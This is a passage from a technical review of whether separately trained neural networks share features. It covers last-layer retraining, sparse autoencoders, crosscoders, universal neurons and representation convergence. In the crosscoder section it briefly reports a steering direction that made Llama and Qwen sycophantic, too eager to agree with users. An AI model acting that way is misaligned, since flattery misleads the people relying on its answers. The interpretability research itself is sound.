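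The loss in these cases is generally not quadratic, so the ellipsoid is an approximation based on the curvature of the loss around the best weights. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) tests ellipsoids on simpler models that add up a separate function of each input variable. On one credit-scoring dataset, enlarging an optimized ellipsoid by about 5% was enough to cover the true Rashomon set. Ellipsoids based only on curvature were less precise.

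This analysis doesn't describe the Rashomon set of a whole network, whose earlier layers can also change and whose loss has many separate minima. The two-feature model proves that identical features are compatible with both predictive multiplicity and failure under distribution shift. It doesn't show that real networks behave this way, which would require their features to be strongly correlated and training to produce readouts that differ along the flat directions.

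An experiment in *Variable Importance Clouds* comes closer to a real network. Dong and Rudin passed 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs through VGG16, an existing image classifier, and recorded 512 features for each. They fitted a logistic regression that used 61 of these features and was about 74% accurate on the same photographs. They then sampled 417 other readouts from the Rashomon set, all using the same 61 features. These readouts differed in how much they relied on the four most important features.

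They chose four representative readouts to see what the differences meant, and altered a photograph separately for each one to make that readout more confident that the photograph showed a dog. The changes were similar overall but differed in detail. Two of the readouts led to something like a dog's head above the animal's body, while the other two led to an eye there.

This shows that real image features can support noticeably different readouts with similar losses. But the researchers sampled the readouts instead of training each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce such differences. All the readouts also used features from a single copy of VGG16, so the experiment doesn't test whether separately trained networks would have the same features.

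## Do trained networks hold the same features but use them differently?

Trained networks allow a more direct test of feature use than the readouts Dong and Rudin sampled. If a network contains a feature that its readout barely uses, replacing only the readout should change the network's behavior.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on datasets with a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscape photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds.

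The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The largest has 3,498 training images and the smallest only 56, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network gets wrong most often.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way.
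2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last one away.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. A penalty on the weights lets the new layer drop irrelevant features.

The frozen layers compute the same activations as before, so only the readout changes. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the procedure to two image datasets and two text datasets:

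| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

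Average accuracy fell on all four datasets. This makes sense if the original readouts were benefiting from the spurious cue, because the average gives most weight to the groups where the cue works.

A second test changed the images instead of the readout. One network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. For another network, which had never seen a mismatched background in training, the grey background raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

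Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two cues therefore combine much as fur and shape do in the two-feature model.

The networks in the table had already trained on large general collections of photographs or text, so they might have learned the useful features there and kept them. To check this, the researchers trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder picture was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck, and it always determined the label. The digit on top matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

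When the match was perfect, the networks followed the top digit and their worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new readout made it high on the digit and clothing versions. When the match was 99% or 95%, new readouts did almost as well on all three versions as networks trained without the misleading digit. Pretraining therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### One network is not two runs

These experiments show that a trained network can contain a useful feature and give it too little weight. But they compare a network with a refitted copy of itself, so the features are identical by design. Two networks trained from different seeds might not share those features. Or they might share the features and put the same excessive weight on the background, in which case differences in readout would not explain why the networks disagree.

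If repeated runs had the same features and differed only in their readouts, refitting the readouts on balanced data should make the runs more alike. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.2 on Waterbirds and from 2.8 to 1.1 on CelebA, but it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 on MultiNLI and from 0.6 to 0.8 on CivilComments. The smaller spread on the two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, is also weak evidence, because accuracies tend to vary less as they approach 100%.

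Refitting the last layer can also fall well short of retraining the whole network. When an image shows one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ImageNet classifier usually identifies the object by its texture. Counting only images classified by either shape or texture, one such classifier chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its last layer on images with altered textures. A network trained only on such images reached 81.4%. Changes to the last layer explain only part of this gap, and the rest presumably comes from earlier layers.

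### When a feature is missing or poorly learned

A readout can only use what the previous layers provide. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested a case where they provide too little. Each image combined a handwritten MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph of an automobile, truck, cat or dog. In the training data, one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. A network could therefore use the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, and the digit to tell which vehicle or animal it was.

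The test images combined both digits with all four kinds of photograph. The network's accuracy was 49.24%, about what it would get by always following the digit, which was misleading half the time. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy to 68.12%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%, so refitting closed only about half the gap.

The original network still told vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, compared with 98.30% for the network trained on photographs alone. But it lacked a good way to tell automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, which the digit had made unnecessary. Du suggests that earlier layers may have lost this information. The result fits an exception that Kirichenko and colleagues had noted. In their work, refitting was least successful when a simple digit perfectly predicted whether the picture showed a car or a truck.

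The correlation does not have to be perfect for a feature to be poorly learned. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that noise matters too. In a one-dimensional version of their model, a core feature x₁ determines the label y, and a spurious feature x₂ follows the label:

y = x₁ + core noise

x₂ = y + spurious noise

On new data, x₂ consists only of the spurious noise. Let c be the variance of the core noise and s the variance of the spurious noise. The training loss is lowest when x₁ has weight s/(c + s) and x₂ has weight c/(c + s), so the network relies more on whichever feature is less noisy.

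Suppose x₁ has a variance of 1 and the network has a single hidden unit. The unit has to blend the two features in these proportions, and refitting the readout can only rescale the blend. The mean squared error on new data is then:

| Core noise c | Spurious noise s | What the hidden unit computes | Error after refitting | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0.11 | 0.10 |
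| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 1.79 | 0.90 |

In the second case, refitting barely helps, since always predicting zero would give an error of 1.90. Real networks have many hidden units, which may let them keep the two features apart. But Ye and colleagues also proved that, in two-layer linear networks with more hidden units, refitting comes close to the lowest possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, and leaves a much higher error when the core noise is much larger.

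Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird always determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. The researchers also took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on images like those with a digit above a harder picture, but with added noise. When the harder picture was the noisier cue, this training made the features less suitable for refitting.

Strong shortcuts can also delay learning. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries, and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The networks generally took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with it more often. With an unlimited supply of new examples, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features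 agreed 99% of the time. With limited data, the slower learning led to worse final performance.

Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons learned the core and spurious features, and that refitting worked mainly by reducing the readout weights on the spurious group. This supports the idea that networks share features but weight them differently. But the delay also suggests that two runs can differ in their features as well as their readouts, if one has learned the core feature more fully than the other when training stops.

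### Why a decodable feature may not be used

The new readouts show that information about the bird is available in the last hidden layer, but not how much the original network used it. Probes have the same limitation, and one study of small transformers shows how much the information available in a network can differ from the information it uses.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained networks to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and the main dataset had 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Even when the opening bracket was at least 10 positions back, the networks closed it correctly at least 98.2% of the time.

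The researchers looked for three quantities inside the networks:

- Depth: the number of brackets currently open. A linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth.
- Distance: how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The correlation for this probe was 0.35.
- The matching opening bracket. At each closing bracket, the second layer directed at least 98% of its attention to the correct one. Evenly spread attention would have given it about 1.3%.

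They then tested distance by removing the probe's directions from the residual stream, and tested the matching bracket by blocking the attention link to it. The table shows how accuracy changed for brackets at least 10 positions apart. The last two rows come from harder versions of the task, with more bracket types or deeper nesting.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
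| Remove the two main directions for distance | 0.0 |
| Remove two random directions | −19.7 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random bracket or other token | −1.4 |

Removing the depth direction did not affect accuracy in the harder versions either. So the networks did not seem to need depth or distance, although both were decodable.

In a further test, however, an attention head did seem to use some of the information that the probes found. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with their keys. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention going to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, depending on how many directions they removed. The results may differ because the probes read the residual stream after the last layer,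 when the attention head has already found the matching bracket. A claim that a network doesn't use a feature should therefore specify which part of the computation it covers.

Sharma and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random seeds. One additional network reached similar accuracy on the brackets but used the attention head in its first layer instead of its second. They found a similar difference among four networks trained to match a verb to its subject in simple sentences, all of which were between 99.2% and 99.4% accurate. In three of them, blocking the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used its first layer, and failed completely only when they blocked the link in both layers.

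This is direct evidence that equally accurate runs can respond differently to the same intervention. However, the networks were tiny, and the exceptions were single runs. The networks may also all perform the same operation in different places, which Trott would call a difference of position. The experiment doesn't establish that the runs share features but weight them differently.

### Comparing related models with crosscoders

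Larger models have too many features for researchers to name them all in advance. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to find features in two models at once. Researchers give both models the same text and train a single set of coefficients to rebuild both sets of activations:

x_A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

x_B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₘbₘ

Each coefficient fᵢ has a direction aᵢ in model A and a direction bᵢ in model B. If bᵢ is almost zero, the feature helps reconstruct only model A's activations, so researchers classify it as exclusive to A. If aᵢ and bᵢ have similar lengths, researchers classify the feature as shared.

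In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to see how a model's features change under preference tuning, which trains the model to give answers that people prefer. They applied six preference-tuning methods to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so "base" here means the version before preference tuning.

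In every comparison, the tuned model kept most of the base model's features. The researchers classed a shared feature as stronger if its direction had grown longer, weaker if it had grown shorter, and redirected if the angle between its directions in the two models was large.

Two tuning methods, KTO and ORPO, kept the most features but affected performance very differently. On a conversation test with a maximum score of 10, Llama scored 6.33 before tuning, 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO. Many of the shared features were weaker after ORPO. A third method, DPO, redirected more of them. Llama scored 6.45 after DPO, even though a linear probe separated preferred answers from rejected ones less accurately than before. So two models can share most of their features and still perform very differently, or perform similarly despite representing those features differently.

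This still isn't a direct test of feature use. The length of a feature's direction indicates how strongly the feature appears in the activations, not how much it affects the output, and Sinha and colleagues did not causally intervene on individual components. Most features could also be expected to survive, because each tuned model began with the base model's weights and training changed them only through small added modules. Two networks trained from different seeds don't share starting weights.

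The share of common features also depends on the crosscoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that the standard design favours shared features, because a shared feature can reduce the error for both models at once. Sinha and colleagues cite research that found the opposite problem, that the pressure to use few features at a time creates false exclusive ones. They reserved 6% of their dictionary for shared features to reduce this risk. The share also depends on how unequal a feature's two lengths must be before it counts as exclusive.

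Jiralerspong and Bricken propose a crosscoder with separate sections for shared features and for those exclusive to each model. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design did, but generally produced more false positives. In this design, the researchers choose what share of the features is exclusive. They set it at 5% when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, so that figure doesn't measure how much the two models have in common.

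The features' effects are more informative. The crosscoder found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views and one in Llama, which comes from a different company, for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature shifted that model's answers in the expected direction.

The researchers also found a direction that made Llama sycophantic, or too eager to agree with the user. They used the shared features to translate this direction into Qwen's activations, where adding it made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This suggests that separately trained models can share features that also have similar effects. But adding a direction doesn't show how much either model relies on it when answering normally.

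### Networks trained to rely on different concepts

The evidence so far mostly concerns networks that share useful features. Researchers can also deliberately train networks to differ. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. It first scores the image on several concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the shape of its beak. It then chooses a class using only those scores.

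The researchers train several of these models together. All of them share a large image network whose weights stay fixed, but each has its own small trainable modules inside it, as well as its own concept scores and classifier. Training minimizes

largest classification loss + λ × largest concept loss − α × average diversity

The first two terms use the worst model in the group, so every model has to be accurate. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the models' concept scores for the same image. The constants λ and α weight the concept loss and diversity.

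Feng and colleagues report that the resulting models relied on clearly different concepts without losing accuracy on five datasets, including images of birds, faces and skin lesions. One model might identify a bird species mainly by its wings and another by its beak. Because each score has a fixed meaning, such as "striped wings", these differences can't come just from rotating the representation.

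The models may differ only in their concept scores, which would be consistent with the idea that equally good networks share their features. A model that gives striped wings a low score may still encode the stripes in an earlier layer, especially since all the models share a fixed network. Probes on the earlier layers could test this. If they decoded the stripes in every model, the models would share the feature and differ in how they turn it into a concept score.

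Deliberately diversified models are also weak evidence of what ordinary training produces. They show that the Rashomon set contains accurate models with different concept scores, but finding them took an explicit reward for diversity. Feng and colleagues found that their method produced more diverse models than several others, including training separate models from different random seeds. They argue that changing the seed often leads to models with similar underlying representations.

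The method has an advantage in this comparison because it directly trains networks to differ in their concept scores. Even so, the result is consistent with ordinary training reaching only a small and relatively uniform part of the Rashomon set.

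## How far do separately trained networks share features?

Feng and colleagues could compare concept scores directly because each score had a fixed meaning. Most networks have no such scores, so researchers usually compare the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These dictionaries can differ even when the networks' features match.

Two experiments help separate differences between SAEs from differences between networks. Training several SAEs on one network shows how much the SAE's seed matters, because the network's features stay the same. Training SAEs on several networks tests whether the features themselves vary, but the result is only informative if researchers know how much SAEs trained on a single network differ.

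### Several SAEs on one network

An SAE's encoder calculates the coefficients f from the activations, and its decoder holds the directions d that the coefficients multiply. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and gave each SAE a dictionary of 32,768 features. Only the random initial weights differed.

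The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

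By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger open language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. As more SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, the share of features with a match rose slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

At least some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

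Overlap between SAEs fell as dictionary size increased and rose with longer training. The SAEs above use a TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input. SAEs of an older design, which instead penalize the total size of the coefficients, overlapped more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

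### Which features reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear when the seed changes. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

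The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to this average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The 0.75 isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because they studied a different network with a larger dictionary and also required the encoder weights to match.

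Unstable features mattered much less to the network's predictions than stable ones. The researchers removed stable or unstable features from an SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened GPT-2's predictions far more.

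Automatically generated explanations mentioned a substring, or fragment of a word, 38.9% of the time for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. With the older type of SAE, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate.

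A control experiment suggests that the stable features come from what GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Many features of the random network still had convincing explanations, so a convincing explanation does not show that a feature is reproducible.

### One plane, many sets of directions

An unstable feature could be absent from the other SAEs, or they could describe the same part of the activations with different directions. Consider activations that vary within a plane, and two dictionaries of three directions each:

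| | Dictionary P | Dictionary Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | p₁ = (1, 0) | q₁ = (−1, 0) |
| Direction 2 | p₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) | q₂ = (0.5, 0.87) |
| Direction 3 | p₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) | q₃ = (0.5, −0.87) |

The directions in each dictionary are 120° apart, so any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two of them, even though an SAE's coefficients can't be negative. The activation (1, 0) is p₁ in the first dictionary and q₂ + q₃ in the second. The activation (0.5, 0.87) is p₁ + p₂ in the first and q₂ in the second.

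Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, the dictionaries share no features, even though they describe the same plane. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better, and the random seed can determine which one an SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions (59–65% of the layer's width) than those of the stable features (about 80%). The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in other SAEs.

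Subspaces this large would overlap considerably by chance, so the overlap alone is not conclusive. But the researchers also trained a classifier to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their directions, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs. This suggests that unstable features tend to lie in the same region of activation space, even when their individual directions differ.

They also built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Separate SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Ambiguity within a subspace can therefore produce unstable features on its own, although the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain all of those in real networks.

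### Universal neurons

Individual neurons are the simplest to compare between networks, because comparing them doesn't require an SAE. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They matched neurons by correlation, as Li and colleagues had done with image networks, but across all layers and using 100 million tokens.

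Some neurons would correlate fairly well by chance, because there are tens of thousands to choose from. So the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the best correlation they found this way from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only about 1.2% of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.2% in the small one met this standard.

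Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. Matching neurons tended to be at similar depths in the different models. The researchers kept the design and training data the same, so networks that differ more would probably share even fewer neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. The neurons appeared early, and more than 80% remained universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly increased the loss, so they also seem to matter to the output.

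The low percentages are evidence that separate networks don't have the same features in the same neurons. The networks could still share features as directions, as networks A and B do in the addition example.

### Nine networks and one rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 preprint by independent researcher Jordan McCann, tests whether separately trained networks share SAE features as directions. McCann took an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m model and ran it on the activations of eight others trained from different seeds.

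He measured the results by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average activation. From the third of the six layers onward, the average explained variance was negative, so the SAE did worse on another model than always predicting the average activation would. He then found the single rotation or reflection R that best aligned the two models' activations at each layer, as in Procrustes alignment. After he applied R, the same SAE's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

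The rotations were large and looked random. For a layer with d dimensions, the size of the difference between R and the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. This sum is close to zero for a random rotation, so with d = 512 the expected difference is √1,024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99. This is plausible, because the residual stream has no preferred axes and each model started from its own random weights.

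However, an SAE's success in reconstructing another model's rotated activations is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. McCann also tested a tiny transformer trained on brackets, and found that its SAE could reconstruct random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore do well on activations that have the right mean and covariance but none of the right features. Rotating one model's activations to match another's may do little more than bring their mean and covariance closer together.

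A stricter test is whether individual features respond to the same tokens. McCann ran the first model's SAE on both models and correlated each feature's activations across the two models. The rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, but many features still did not respond to the same text in both models. This mismatch can't come from two SAEs learning different dictionaries, because the test uses only one SAE.

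McCann also took steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour) from the first model and added them to the others. They did not transfer properly without the rotation. He did not report results for the same test with the rotation, so the experiment shows that the models use different coordinates, but not that the rotation is enough to carry a feature's effect from one model to another.

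In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says he is confident in the main results but asks for scrutiny and notes that he has not tested models with more than 10 billion parameters. Independent replication matters because the claim is general and the models he tested are small.

### Why did the unrotated dictionaries match?

One of McCann's results seems to conflict with a random rotation. He also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. On average, each direction's best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

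If the models' features differed by a random rotation R, this number should be very low. A feature with direction d in one model would have direction Rd in the other, and in 512 dimensions these would be almost perpendicular. McCann's dictionaries each contain 4,096 directions, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

McCann's explanation, that the decoders line up while the encoders read from rotated axes, doesn't resolve the conflict. The decoder has to rebuild the same activations that the encoder reads, so if the activations rotate, the directions that represent their features must rotate too.

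A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that SAE directions stay near their starting values while the loss falls. They also trained SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs reconstructed activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs of the older type, which McCann also used.

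Suppose two SAEs start with the same directions, and after training each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to its starting point. If the changes in the two SAEs are unrelated, the cosine similarity between their final directions is about 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92. McCann measured this value, and it could arise even if the models shared no features.

The preprint does not state whether the SAEs shared their initial weights, but some earlier SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to the close matches that other researchers had found between SAEs in that collection.

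In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on a single Pythia model of the same size as McCann's. The average best match between SAEs had a cosine of at most 0.32. They used TopK SAEs, which tend to agree less than the type McCann used, so the comparison is not exact. It would still be surprising if SAEs on different models agreed so much more than SAEs on the same one.

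Training each SAE with a different seed would test this explanation. If it is right, the unrotated similarity should fall nearly to chance. The rotation could still be real, because McCann found it from the activations, not the dictionaries.

### Do larger models converge?

The comparisons so far involve networks of the same design. Networks that differ in design and training data may be alike in only some respects. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two language models for code, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. For 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, he looked for neurons that were active whenever code used the concept but not when its keyword merely appeared, for example in a comment.

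The two models had broadly similar rankings of concepts by their share of concept-specific neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were most distinctive around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. With only two models, the study can't show which difference in design or training caused this difference in layers. It also compares how concept-specific the neurons are, so it doesn't show that the models encode each concept with the same feature.

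In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim that models become more alike as they become more capable. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it predicts that capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or the kind of input they process, such as images or text.

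Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers find the inputs with the most similar representations in one model, do the same in another, and count the inputs that appear in both lists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between similarity and performance appears only with nearest-neighbour measures.

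Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. For example, the CKA score for two tables of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d units, is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, the score rises from 0.09 for 100 units to 0.80 for 4,000. This happens because the random vectors for any two inputs are almost perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so every table of similarities between inputs looks much the same.

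To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with scores computed after shuffling which inputs were paired. The trend towards greater similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare whole representations, but it remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Models agreed on which inputs were close together, but not on how close they were.

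Suppose one model places a cat, a dog and a car at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the car is much further from the other two in the second. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument implies the distances should match too, which a nearest-neighbour score doesn't test.

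*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if models did converge, this would not show that they had found a single underlying reality. They could have learned the same statistical patterns from similar data.

The corrected results support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. They suggest that models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, but models can agree on this and still use different features. For example, two models could both place cats near dogs, one because it encodes fur and the other because it encodes body shape.

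### Can an invertible transformation scramble the features?

All these comparisons assume that a network's features are meaningful in the first place. Srinivas questions this. As Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, puts it, neural network features are "inherently arbitrary". Training minimizes the loss, which depends only on the outputs, but interpretability researchers study the internals. If a layer has activations h and the rest of the network computes g(h), one can apply any invertible transformation T and have the following layers undo it:

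g(h) = g(T⁻¹(T(h)))

If the next part of the network undoes T, the network's outputs stay the same for every input, but T(h) might be unintelligible. Braun and colleagues' matrix Q is a linear example of T, but T can also be nonlinear. Suppose h contains two features, x₁ and x₂, and T replaces x₂ with x₂ + x₁². The next part of the network can recover x₂ by subtracting x₁², but no linear probe could, and no rotation would align the two representations.

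This argument shows that scrambled networks exist, but not that training produces them. Undoing T also takes computation, and a network of fixed size may not have the capacity for it. Srinivas argues that the loss does not prevent scrambling. If trained networks have readable features, something other than the loss must produce them, and he thinks it is risky to rely on structure that appears by accident.

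### What could prevent scrambling?

If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time, the activations can reveal their directions. Suppose each activation in the earlier plane lies along p₁, p₂ or p₃. Dictionary P then needs one direction to represent each activation and dictionary Q needs two, so a penalty on the number or total size of the coefficients favours P. The ambiguity returns if the activations fill the plane.

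SAEs can miss the true feature directions even when sparse features exist. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other SAE designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

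Extra constraints can make SAEs more consistent. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large SAE weights and increased the share of matching features from under 2% to about 35%, using a strict definition of a match like that of Paulo and Belrose. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this accounts for much of the improvement. More features may match across SAEs when the SAEs don't represent the less reproducible ones.

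In layers that treat each neuron separately, the network's design rules out most rotations of the activations. The design doesn't rule out rotations in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons matched across networks much better than random mixtures of neurons did, which suggests that individual neurons are meaningful axes, but only a small minority of neurons were universal.

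Srinivas also doubts that researchers can rely on features being linear. Linear features often describe trained networks well, but the loss doesn't require them.

**Matching up to rotation.** Researchers can also treat rotations as arbitrary and remove them before comparing networks, but this does not remove the nonlinear T above. McCann's results suggest that rotation accounts for some of the difference between seeds. Correlations remain modest after rotation is removed, perhaps because of more complicated transformations or because the features really differ.

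Srinivas himself proposes regularizing the network while it trains, so that it has less freedom to arrange its features. He compares this to training for smoothness, which makes a network's gradients less arbitrary. He leaves open which constraints would work best.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, go further and choose the features in advance. Before training their language model Steerling-8B, they compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. A module just before the output then divides the score of each possible token y into a sum:

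score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the part that the concepts don't explain. Two training runs would produce different weights, but the concepts would keep the same labels and the same place in the calculation. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

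However, a variable with the same label can still differ in meaning between runs. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. It might carry that information in one run but not in another. The layers before the concept module can also differ between runs. And because the researchers impose the shared concepts, the method can make networks more alike but can't measure how alike they would otherwise be.

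### What "shared" can mean

Researchers who say that two networks share a feature may mean any of four things. Each allows the networks to differ in other ways:

| What the networks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
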